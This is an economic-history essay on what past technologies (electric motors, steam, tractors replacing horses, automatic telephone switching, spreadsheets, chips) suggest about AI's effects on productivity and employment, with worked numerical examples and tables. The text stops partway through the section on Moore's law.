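In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle economists call Solow's paradox. David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos. He matched 1879–81 in electric power with 1969–70 in computing, which makes 1990 equivalent to about 1900. Around 1900 electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. On this view, computers were missing from the productivity statistics because firms had barely begun to reorganise around them.

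American productivity growth did accelerate soon afterwards. Output per hour in business outside farming grew by 1.5 per cent a year in 1991–95 and 2.4 per cent in 1996–2001, according to estimates reproduced in Crafts (2004), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. This supports David less than it first appears to, because about 1.8 of the 2.4 points came from more efficient production of information and communications technology and from firms buying more of it. The contribution of productivity growth elsewhere, where the benefits of reorganised work should appear, fell from 0.6 to 0.5 points. In the 1920s, by contrast, the gain was mostly in the factories that used the motors.

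David and Wright argued that the history of the dynamo showed only that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. That history could not show that a surge had to come, or when, because the outcome depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

### Steam was slower still

Crafts's figures for British steam power show the delay that Kishtainy describes. Stationary steam engines added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Their contribution reached 0.12 points in 1850–70 and 0.14 in 1870–1910. Crafts also cites an earlier estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower without James Watt's improved engine of 1769.

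Steam power spread slowly mostly because early engines were limited in capability and expensive to run. In 1830 steam supplied no more power than water wheels did. A typical Lancashire textile mill paid about £20 a year for each horsepower of steam in both 1800 and 1830. As engineers learned to build safe high-pressure boilers, the cost fell to £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Electric motors, by contrast, were useful long before most factories had changed enough to benefit fully from them. If AI keeps getting better and cheaper, the history of steam is little reason to expect a long delay, but the history of the motor might still be one.

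In the working-paper version of his steam study, Crafts (2003) also calculates that information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in 1974–90, more than steam engines and railways together had ever added in Britain. He thinks the real puzzle in Solow's paradox is why economists expected so much of computers so soon. The comparison slightly favours computers, because statisticians adjusted their prices for improving quality but not those of steam engines. Crafts roughly estimates that this adds nearly 0.2 points to the computer figure.

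According to the working paper, steam power took about eighty years after Watt's engine to have a major effect, and electricity took about forty years after the first commercial power stations. Kishtainy expects a shorter wait for AI based on these two cases and computers, but three technologies are too few to extrapolate from.

### The productivity J-curve

Kishtainy reports that some people have already declared a productivity paradox for AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson suggest that this would happen with any general-purpose technology, because the way statisticians record investment makes productivity look too low at first and too high later. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like the letter J.

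When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count the machine as investment, which is part of output. When a firm pays its own staff to redesign procedures and retrain colleagues, it also creates something of lasting value, but statisticians mostly count only the hours they worked. Suppose 100 workers each make one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the work instead. Annual output of goods falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although everyone is working as usefully as before.

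Then the ten workers return to making goods, and the new methods raise output to 115. Measured productivity is now 15 per cent above its starting level. But the firm is also using an asset that took twenty worker-years to build. If wear and a normal return on that asset come to 3 units a year, the firm is producing 115 units from 103 units' worth of inputs, and the true gain is about 12 per cent.

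| Stage | Goods produced | Measured productivity | Productivity with reorganisation counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| During the two years | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Afterwards | 115 | 1.15 | 1.12 |

Factories do produce more goods later, but it is a mistake to count the whole increase as a free gain. The dip is also real, in that customers get fewer goods in the meantime.

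The J-curve shows how a valuable technology can coincide with weak productivity figures, but a useless one can too. If the ten workers had wasted their two years, the statistics would have shown the same 10 per cent fall. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to study firms that have finished reorganising, or measure the spending directly. The theory also doesn't predict how long the dip lasts. Total factor productivity in American factories kept growing slowly between 1899 and 1919, so any dip must have been small enough for other improvements to hide it.

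### Which of these delays apply to AI

AI reaches most users as software over a network that already exists, which removes some of the obstacles that factories faced.

| Cause of delay in factories | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|
| Utilities had to build power stations and lines | Much less. AI companies need data centres, but most customers already have computers and an internet connection. |
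| Old plants still worked | Partly. Firms can keep their computers, but old databases and business software can be hard to connect to AI. |
| Toolmakers had to redesign machines | Partly. Many programs assume a human user, though developers can update software faster than a factory can replace its lathes. |
| Managers had to learn how to use motors well | Yes. They have to decide which tasks to hand over, how to check the results and who answers for mistakes. |

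People who expect slow change can reply that adoption was not held up by the delivery of electricity. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, but it became common only in the 1920s. Factories that generated their own electricity did not have to wait for a utility, and they accounted for most motor capacity in the first decade of the century, when group drive was still the usual choice. Sellers knew that a motor alone was not enough, and in 1905 the utility Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work for free.

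Britain's experience also supports the reply. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that management and schooling explain much of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had also lost export markets and struggled with an overvalued pound.

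Reorganisation did take longer than delivery, but largely because reorganising a factory meant abandoning a building and machinery that still worked. An office has much less to scrap. Reorganising one mostly takes staff time and retraining, and risks errors while old and new methods run side by side. These obstacles could delay the benefits of AI for years, but they are a poor basis for expecting another forty-year wait. Unlike a motor, AI may also be able to do part of the reorganising, for instance by rewriting the software that connects departments.

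New firms can avoid much of the delay. In 1897, when electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the power used to drive factory machinery, the Keating Wheel Company opened a factory in Connecticut with workshops in six wings, a layout that would have been very hard to power from a central line shaft. If firms built around AI are much more productive, the pace of change will depend more on how quickly they can take customers from established companies than on how quickly those companies reorganise.

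## Horses and engines, 1900 to 1960

In cotton mills and electrified factories, machines took over some people's work while others found new jobs. Horses and mules are the clearest case of machines replacing a whole class of worker. Around 1910 they supplied nearly all the pulling power on American farms. Half a century later, tractors, cars and lorries did almost all of this work, and most of the animals were gone. People who fear that AI will do the same to human workers often cite this example.

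### The fall in numbers

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The table combines the paper's tractor figures with animal counts from USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*, a set of farm census tables. The power figure in the last row is for 1960.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of pulling power |
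|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | 72% | 97% |

Steam had not reduced these numbers, which rose from 4.3 million animals in the 1840 census to nearly six times as many in 1920. Steam tractors existed by the 1870s, but they weighed over 30,000 pounds, sank into all but the driest soils and sometimes exploded, as White explains in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*.

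Once the number of animals on farms began to fall, it fell fairly steadily, by between 4.7 and 6.3 million a decade. The decline elsewhere was much faster. Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate that the number of horses off farms fell from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925.

### Why the tractor took decades

Companies sold the first petrol tractors in 1902. Early models ploughed well but were too heavy and too low to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton, so most farmers who bought one still needed horses. In the mid-1920s International Harvester introduced the Farmall, a lighter tractor with enough ground clearance to work among row crops. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. In 1940 about four fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules, but soon afterwards most farms no longer needed them.

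Horses also became cheaper. Breeders could not quickly reduce the supply of an animal that works for many years, so when demand fell, the price did too. After adjusting for inflation, the price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Tractors raised farm output, which lowered the price of feed. Lower prices for horses and feed helped horses compete for a while, particularly in the South, where Californian tractor dealers sent animals they had taken in part exchange.

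Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, emphasise wages. Farming with horses took more human labour than farming with tractors, so it became less attractive when labour was expensive. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. In their model, farmers choose whatever is most profitable each year, unhindered by habit, ignorance or lack of credit. The model still reproduces the slow S-curve of tractor numbers once it includes wages and the improving quality of tractors. Much of the apparent delay in adoption was due to the slow improvement of tractors themselves. The slow spread is therefore weak evidence that credit or habit held farmers back, though both may still have mattered.

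Horse breeders reacted much faster than the animal counts suggest. Olmstead and Rhode studied the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of rearing it. They found that a lasting 10 per cent fall in this ratio reduced the share of foals in the horse population by 7 to 9 per cent. By the mid-1920s horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of the new pulling power that farmers acquired, although they still provided most of the existing power. Breeders were soon raising only about half the young animals needed to maintain the population.

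The number of horses fell mainly because old animals died and breeders did not replace them. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that only 6 per cent of those that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, though the share was nearly half by 1956. A count of foals would have given a much earlier warning of the decline than a count of horses. In a human occupation, the nearest equivalent to the number of foals is the number of newcomers whom employers train and hire.

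### Steady improvement and sudden replacement

Andy Jones's *Horses* applies this history to AI. Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, gave it as a five-minute talk in the summer of 2025 and published it that December. He claims that engines improved by about 20 per cent a decade for two centuries but had no effect on horses for most of that time, and that 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

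A simple example shows how steady progress can have this effect. Suppose horses do any farm task for $10 a day. An engine at first costs $80 a day for the task that suits it best and $160 for the task that suits it worst. Ranked from best suited to worst, each task costs the same percentage more than the one before. All engine costs halve every twenty years, and farmers switch each task to the engine as soon as it costs no more than a horse.

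| Year | Engine's cost, easiest task | Engine's cost, hardest task | Share of tasks left to horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $160 | 100% |
| 40 | $20 | $40 | 100% |
| 60 | $10 | $20 | 100% |
| 70 | $7 | $14 | 50% |
| 80 | $5 | $10 | 0% |

The engine gets cheaper at the same percentage rate for eighty years, but all the replacement happens in the last twenty. The length of the changeover is

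D × log₂(R)

where D is the time in which the engine's cost halves and R is the cost of the hardest task divided by the cost of the easiest. Here R is 2, so the changeover takes one halving time. If the hardest task cost eight times as much as the easiest, it would take sixty years. Replacement is therefore sudden only when the machine improves quickly or finds all the tasks about equally hard. This may be why horses disappeared so much faster from city streets, where they mostly pulled vehicles along roads, than from farms, where they did many different jobs.

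Jones exaggerates how sudden the change was. The census shows that the number of horses fell by 60 per cent between 1930 and 1950, and a fall of 88 per cent took from 1920 to 1959.

His second example is chess. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and he estimates that chess programs gained about 50 points a year for forty years. A grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 per cent ten years later. Under the standard Elo formula, a player who is d points stronger than an opponent can expect to score

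1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. This is a logistic curve, so a steady rise in rating produces an S-curve in results. A score of 90 per cent requires a lead of about 380 points. Going from 90 to 10 per cent therefore takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at Jones's rate rather than ten, which is still short compared with forty years of progress. *Step changes from steady progress*, a commentary on the essay, warns that people who have seen years of one-sided results tend to assume that they have equally long left.

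Jones's third example is part of his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December Anthropic's AI model Claude became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later Jones was getting 80 per cent fewer questions. By then Claude was answering 30,000 a month, at what he says was a thousandth of his cost. He hopes people will have the two decades he thinks horses had, but he expects much less time.

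This is good evidence that a single task can switch within months. We can't infer much from it about how long a whole job takes to switch, because that depends on how much harder the job's other tasks are for AI. An AI company is also an unusually favourable place to automate answering questions about AI.

### Leontief's comparison

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, the economist Wassily Leontief (1979) compared workers with horses to criticise a popular statistic, output per worker. If tractors replace horses while the harvest stays the same, the harvest per horse keeps rising. By this measure, horses were most productive just before they disappeared. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that employers still need the workers.

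Leontief developed the comparison in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. Many economists assumed that workers who lost jobs in one industry would find them in another, perhaps after retraining. Leontief argued that this was no more certain than horses finding another use after losing their work on farms and roads. Lower wages could postpone replacement, just as smaller rations of oats could have kept horses competitive for longer. But machines keep improving, and there is a minimum that a horse or a person needs to live. In the example above, halving the cost of horses to $5 would delay every switch by twenty years without preventing any of them.

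The mass unemployment that Leontief feared did not arrive in the following decades. *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, points out that the technology the Luddites attacked went on to lift most of humanity above subsistence. This strong record does not rule out mass unemployment later. The number of horses had grown throughout the age of steam, and in 1918 nothing in that growth showed that an engine would soon be able to do their remaining work.

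### The argument that people have nowhere left to move

Leontief also explained why people had done better than horses. Engines took over physical work, but people still had to control increasingly complicated machinery, so demand for mental work rose and wages rose with it. He thought computers would end this pattern. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes him writing in 1982 that machines which had displaced human muscle were giving way to machines that took over the functions of the human nervous system. People who lost physical work could move to mental work, but if machines do that too, the argument runs, people have no other kind of work to move to.

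Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor was saving the labour of at least 1.7 million farm workers, which accounts for about 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. According to White, many people who left farming found jobs in factories and services. Horses that lost their farm work had no such alternative, because cars and lorries had already replaced them for most work in towns.

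The second half depends on how much mental work machines can do. They have taken over some of it before, such as connecting telephone calls and doing sums, and people moved to other mental work. Many jobs, such as plumbing and nursing, also combine thinking with skilled movement. An AI system that outperforms every lawyer would still need a capable robot to mend a pipe. Leontief made an exception for creative imagination, though this seems less safe now that software writes stories and makes pictures on request.

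So people would have other work to move into until machines could do nearly everything, including manual work. But if millions of office workers crowded into the remaining trades, they could push down pay, as newcomers to handloom weaving did after 1800.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists reply that people would have useful work even if machines were better at everything. They rely on the theory of comparative advantage, which Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even when its trading partner makes every product more efficiently. Suppose an AI system and a person can each do two tasks, at these hourly rates:

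| | Contracts drafted | Or invoices checked |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 200 |
| Person | 1 | 10 |

The AI system is better than the person at both checking invoices and drafting contracts. But if the person spends an hour checking ten invoices, the system saves three minutes, in which it can draft five contracts. The person could have drafted only one in that hour. As long as the system's time is limited, having the person check invoices increases total output.

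The same example shows how low the wage can be. An employer will pay no more for the person's hour than for the three minutes of computing that it saves. If the system costs $100 an hour, the highest possible wage is $5. If it costs $1 an hour, the highest possible wage is 5 cents. In general,

w ≤ c × h/a

where w is the hourly wage, c is the hourly cost of the AI system, and h and a are the person's and the system's hourly output at the task the person does. Nothing in the theory keeps w above the cost of food and rent. Even the guarantee of some work assumes that hiring is free. If supervising the person and correcting mistakes costs more than 5 cents an hour, there is no job at all.

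Comparative advantage also applied to horses, and it kept some of them at work. Csorba reports that in 1956 about a third of American farms still used horses or mules for at least one day of farm work, but two thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days that year. Breeders had stopped replacing most of the animals because they were now worth less than they cost to rear.

Two things could keep human wages higher than this. Chips and electricity may stay scarce, which would keep c high for as long as demand for AI grows faster than supply. AI could also make goods so cheap that a small wage buys a lot. This is more likely for software and legal advice than for housing, because cheaper AI doesn't create more land in cities.

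### Property, votes and the demand for human work

Unlike horses, people can own land or shares in the companies that make the machines. Property would protect those who have enough of it to live on. Most households depend mainly on wages, so it would protect them only if ownership spread much more widely.

Votes could protect more people. Leontief joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed ones out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. He seriously proposed sharing out the remaining work through shorter hours and supplementing wages with public payments. He noted that the average working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, and had hardly changed since. Sharing work and income in this way is the best answer to the fear of poverty, but it accepts that the market may stop providing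 a living. It also works only if voters can make governments tax the owners of the machines.

Horses were large consumers, but this did not protect them from being replaced. Before 1920, farm animals kept for work ate the produce of about 22 per cent of American cropland. When they disappeared, farmers used the land to feed people and cattle. Olmstead and Rhode think the extra food lowered prices and added to farmers' troubles between the wars, but farmers did not go back to horses. The example counts against the argument some people make that companies can't replace everyone because they would have no customers left. Companies can sell to wealthy owners, governments and one another, and workers who lose their wages remain important customers only if they have another source of income.

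People also pay for some things because a human does them. Stafford observes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that people still watch chess tournaments and pay for live music, although machines play better chess than any person. Something similar happened with horses. By 1999 the United States had 5.3 million, more than in 1960 but only about a fifth of the number on farms in 1918, and owners kept almost all of them for recreation. A larger share of people could keep their work, since many parents and patients may insist on a human teacher or nurse. But somebody has to be able to pay them, and only a small fraction of good chess players make a living from the game.

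## Telephone operators, clerks and human calculators

Machines took over mental work long before today's AI, including most calculating, the connecting of telephone calls, and much of the work of bookkeepers, typists and bank tellers. These cases are closer precedents for AI in offices than looms or tractors are. The best evidence on what happened to the workers comes from the automation of telephone switchboards.

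### People who calculated for a living

Until the middle of the twentieth century, the word "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations by hand. Astronomers, navigators and engineers needed the tables of numbers that these people produced. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the production of new logarithm tables like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group broke them down into simple steps, and several dozen people with little mathematical training did the additions and subtractions. Once the work had been reduced to simple arithmetic in a fixed order, a machine could in principle do it. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculators in England from the 1820s, drew on de Prony's example.

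The American agency that later became NASA employed women as computers at its Langley laboratory in Virginia from 1935. Many had degrees in mathematics. Electronic machines took over most of the arithmetic in the 1950s and 1960s, and some of the women learned to program them. Because the occupation was small, we can learn little from its end about how a labour market changes when a machine takes over a common job.

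### The switchboard

Telephone operators were far more numerous. In 1920 they made up about 2 per cent of working American women. Most worked for AT&T, which dominated the country's telephone service and by the early 1920s was the largest employer in the United States. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes the work. A caller told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she plugged a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. At busy times she might take 200 to 300 calls an hour, while also timing calls and writing out tickets for billing. The job required quick hands, legible writing, fast mental arithmetic and patience with irritable customers.

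Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. In later versions, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses down the line. The pulses moved a series of switches at the exchange until they completed the circuit. The machine therefore took over both choosing the line and physically connecting it. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

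### Cities as an experiment

Automation usually arrives gradually and alongside other changes, which makes its effect on workers hard to isolate. But a town's telephones usually switched to dialling all at once, within a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used such differences in timing as a natural experiment. They collected the dates from company archives and newspapers and combined them with census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main comparison covers 261 towns and cities that switched before the 1940 census and nearly 2,600 that did not. They left out places with more than 100,000 people in 1920, because big cities switched one exchange at a time.

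The method subtracts the change in places that kept their switchboards from the change in places that switched to dialling. The difference is the effect of dialling if both groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. They might not have, since the places that switched were larger and richer. The economists therefore adjusted for population, and they found that young women's employment had been moving similarly in both groups before the switch.

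AT&T hired mainly young, white, American-born women as operators. After a town adopted mechanical switching, the number of these women working as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 per cent.

National totals were slow to show this. The telephone industry had 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The number rose in the 1920s because the network was growing so fast, even though nearly a third of AT&T's telephones had switched to dialling by 1930. The ages of the operators changed sooner. Young, white, American-born women made up 69 per cent of them in 1920, 59 per cent in 1930 and only 28 per cent in 1940. The number of newcomers was a better warning than the total number of operators, just as the number of foals was a better warning than the total number of horses on American farms.

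### What happened to the operators

Researchers can rarely follow women through old censuses, because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to trace more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these operators with other working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods.

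Ten years later, operators whose town had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a relative reduction of about a third. Few had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards in hotels and hospitals.

Women over 25 suffered most. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be in work at all than they would have been without the switch. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Many of them would have left soon anyway, since up to 40 per cent of operators quit every year.

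Among operators of all ages who still had work, those from towns that had switched were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than those held by operators from other towns. This figure uses typical pay for each occupation, so it could miss larger individual losses. A government survey published in 1933 followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. After a year, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, but many of them had been unemployed for a time and were earning less than before.

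### The next cohort of young women

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The table shows how dialling changed the occupations of working women aged 16 to 25, again counting only those who were white and American-born.

| Occupation | Change in share of jobs, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
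| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 (could be chance) |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 (could be chance) |

Women in their early twenties often moved into secretarial jobs, which paid about as well as switchboard work. Teenagers more often took waitressing jobs, which paid less.

Dialling had almost no measurable effect on the share of young women in work. The estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The switch removed operating jobs for only 0.66 per cent of all young women, so employment could have fallen by that full amount without the data clearly showing it. This is unlikely, because other occupations grew by almost exactly the number of operating jobs lost. The effect on wages is even less certain, as Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of a fall but couldn't rule out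 a drop of 10 per cent.

Other employers may have wanted these women for new kinds of work. The economists found that most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, for instance. They regard this growth as an example of the reinstatement effect. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because they could not observe the new tasks directly and the pattern did not appear for waitresses. Cheaper telephone calls can't explain the demand, since AT&T usually asked for higher rates after switching a town. Greater efficiency can't explain it either, because dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year for each telephone.

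Recovery also depended on a healthy economy. Employment did fall after the switch in places hit hardest by the early years of the Great Depression. The effect was also worse in towns that relied on manufacturing, which mostly employed men and offered young women few alternatives.

The automation of telephone switchboards is good evidence that a local economy can absorb the sudden loss of a common office job. But automatic dialling replaced only the work of connecting calls, so people who would have made good operators could type, file or serve customers instead. AI can already do parts of all these jobs. If it takes over an occupation and its nearest substitutes at the same time, young people will have to find work that needs different skills.

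### Why AT&T took so long

AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in 1978, almost ninety years after Strowger's invention. The company had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment, so the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply.

Automation was delayed partly because the early machines were not good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The machines did not match operators for speed and accuracy until around 1917, when the company's engineers began to recommend them for large cities.

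Another obstacle that Feigenbaum and Gross emphasise is that almost everything else in the business relied on operators. Automating the narrow task of connecting a call therefore meant changing most of the company. Operators recorded how long calls lasted, which billing depended on, and helped callers who did not know a number. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but nobody could enter a name on a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T printed letters next to the digits to let people dial the first letters of the name. It also had to replace handsets and directories, teach customers to dial and persuade regulators to approve new prices.

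After 1919 the main reason for delay was that small towns had little to gain. With n subscribers, the number of possible connections is

n(n − 1)/2

A city with 45,000 subscribers has over a billion possible connections, and one with ten times as many subscribers has about a hundred times as many possible connections. Operators in big cities had to pass calls between exchanges and navigate larger switchboards, so costs rose faster than the number of customers. Machines were therefore most valuable in the largest cities. By 1940, 98 per cent of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least partly adopted dialling, compared with only 7 per cent of those outside the top five hundred.

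State-owned telephone services took about as long to automate as AT&T did, so AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly may not explain its slowness. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

For AI, this suggests that a task's connections to other work in an organisation matter as much as its difficulty. A bank can add software that flags suspicious card payments without changing much else. Replacing a clerk whose notes feed into billing, stock control and customer service takes longer, even if the software does each part of the job well. The economics of small towns apply less well to AI, because a small firm can rent the same model as a large one without installing any equipment.

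### Work that can be written down as rules

The telephone switch worked because engineers could state exactly what an operator did to connect a local call. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane built a general account of computers and jobs on this idea. They called a task routine if a programmer could write it down as explicit rules, even if people found it hard, as they do adding a thousand numbers. Cleaning a hotel room is not routine in this sense, because although most people find it easy, it is very hard to describe as a set of rules.

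| Kind of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine mental | Calculation, record-keeping, simple customer service | Replace workers |
| Routine manual | Repetitive assembly, sorting | Replace workers |
| Non-routine mental | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people | Make workers more productive |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning, driving a lorry | Little effect |

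They found that the American industries that adopted computers fastest also moved fastest from routine work to non-routine mental work. These industries may have differed from others in other ways, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction.

Other economists used the same account to explain why middle-wage jobs were declining in many rich countries. Much routine work was in offices and factories and paid fairly well. Non-routine work was mostly either well paid, like management, or badly paid, like cleaning and care. When computers took over routine tasks, employment shifted towards both ends of the pay scale. This account explains the decline of bookkeeping clerks and typists better than the older idea that machines replace the least skilled, since cleaners have less formal training than bookkeepers but were much harder to replace.

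### Knowing more than we can tell

The account also implied that if a programmer has to write down every rule, a computer can't do a task whose rules nobody can state. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how, and an experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can explain why. For decades this limit seemed to protect most professional work and much manual work from automation.

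Systems that learn from examples avoid this limit. To build one that detects tumours, engineers start with a program that contains millions of adjustable numbers and give it scans that doctors have labelled. Whenever its answer is wrong, a procedure shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the program can classify new scans, although nobody has written rules describing what a tumour looks like. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. That text reflects skills its writers could not have explained, such as judging which argument will persuade a reader.

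This method needs either many examples or a reliable way to score attempts. Contracts and computer programs exist in huge numbers, and a computer can often check whether a program works. Records of how a plumber's hands move behind a sink are much scarcer, which is one reason manual work has been harder to automate. It is also difficult to check why a system gave a particular answer, since nobody wrote the rules down. Employers may therefore keep people in charge of decisions that could do serious harm, even where the system is usually right.

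The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks is therefore a poor guide to which jobs are safe from AI. Medical diagnosis and legal writing counted as non-routine, and so as protected, in 2003, but both produce the kind of written record that AI learns from.

### When cheaper work creates more jobs

Automating part of a job can increase employment in it. Bank tellers are the standard example. The economist James Bessen attributed the growth in their numbers to cash machines, which let banks run each branch with fewer tellers. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. When each branch needs fifteen tellers instead of twenty, the total number of tellers rises if the number of branches grows by more than a third, and falls if it grows by less.

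Cash machines were only part of the cause, since American states and Congress were also removing restrictions on where banks could open branches. The growth stopped when customers began to bank online and by telephone. Cash machines had taken over one of the tellers' tasks, but these customers no longer had a reason to visit a branch. Banks then closed branches, and the number of tellers fell.

Spreadsheets had a more mixed effect on jobs. Before they went on sale in 1979, changing one figure in a budget meant recalculating every total that depended on it. Afterwards a manager could see in seconds how a 5 per cent fall in sales would affect the budget. Demand for such analysis grew greatly, as did the number of accountants and financial analysts, while the number of bookkeeping clerks fell. The jobs that spreadsheets created went mostly to people with more education than the clerks who had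 done the calculations.

Extra demand protects workers only if the additional output still requires their labour. Banks needed more tellers as they opened more branches, but telephone companies did not need more operators to handle more local calls once callers could dial for themselves. If AI halves the time a lawyer spends on a contract, cheaper contracts may bring in enough clients to keep every lawyer busy. But extra demand for contracts will not help lawyers if clients can get a reliable one without them.

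### Is this the first time for the most educated?

Automation displaced some highly educated workers before AI, so the historian Louis Hyman's claim that it is now displacing the most educated workers for the first time is too strong if taken literally. The women who calculated at Langley were among the most educated of their generation, and electronic computers ended their occupation. Telephone operators were also better educated than average. Employers expected them to have finished high school, whereas American women born in 1890 had spent just over eight years in school on average, and those born in 1925 nearly eleven.

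But Hyman is right about the larger pattern. Human calculators were a small group, and operators, typists and clerks were in the middle of the labour market. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and managers mostly gained from earlier office machines, which did the routine parts of their work and made the rest more valuable. Autor, Levy and Murnane thought this explained much of the growing demand for graduates in the late twentieth century. AI is the first technology that can do non-routine mental tasks in many graduate professions at once. This doesn't yet mean that graduates are losing their jobs, and economists still disagree about how much AI has affected the employment of programmers and other office workers since 2023.

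A long education has usually protected people well from automation, but mainly because machines could do only what people could write down as rules. That record is therefore weak evidence that a degree will protect people from AI. Graduates could also find it harder to change occupation than most operators did. Automating the switchboard did the most lasting damage to older women who had made a career of the work. Similarly, many professionals have spent a decade or more on training and early practice that may be worth little in another field.

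## Computer chips, aircraft and solar power: when growth curves flattened

People who expect AI to stop improving soon often say that every exponential in technology turns out to be an S-curve. Computer chips, aircraft and solar panels have long enough records to test this. Most individual methods of making something faster or cheaper ran into limits, but the technology often kept improving because engineers switched to another method. It was very hard to tell from the curves alone when growth would slow.

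### Moore's law and its successive methods

A computer chip is a piece of silicon carrying tiny electrical switches called transistors. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast that it would double every two years instead. This forecast became known as Moore's law, and chips kept close to it for about half a century. Doubling every two years means growing by 41 per cent a year, or 35 per cent if compounded continuously. At that rate, the number of transistors multiplies by about three million over 43 years.

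This required several changes of method. Manufacturers print a chip's pattern with light, which cannot print details much finer than its wavelength. They therefore moved from violet light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres to ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres, and around 2019 to extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres. Flat transistors eventually became so small that they leaked current when switched off, so from about 2011 manufacturers built them as upright fins.

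A hypothetical example shows how a series of methods, each with a limit, can produce growth that seems to have no limit. Suppose three methods each follow a logistic curve with an initial growth rate of 50 per cent a year. Each method after the first has a ceiling ten times as high as the previous one's and reaches its inflection point ten years later. Engineers always use whichever method performs best at the time.

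| Year | Method A (ceiling 100) | Method B (ceiling 1,000) | Method C (ceiling 10,000) | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 92 | 76 | 5.5 | 92 |
| 10 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 500 |
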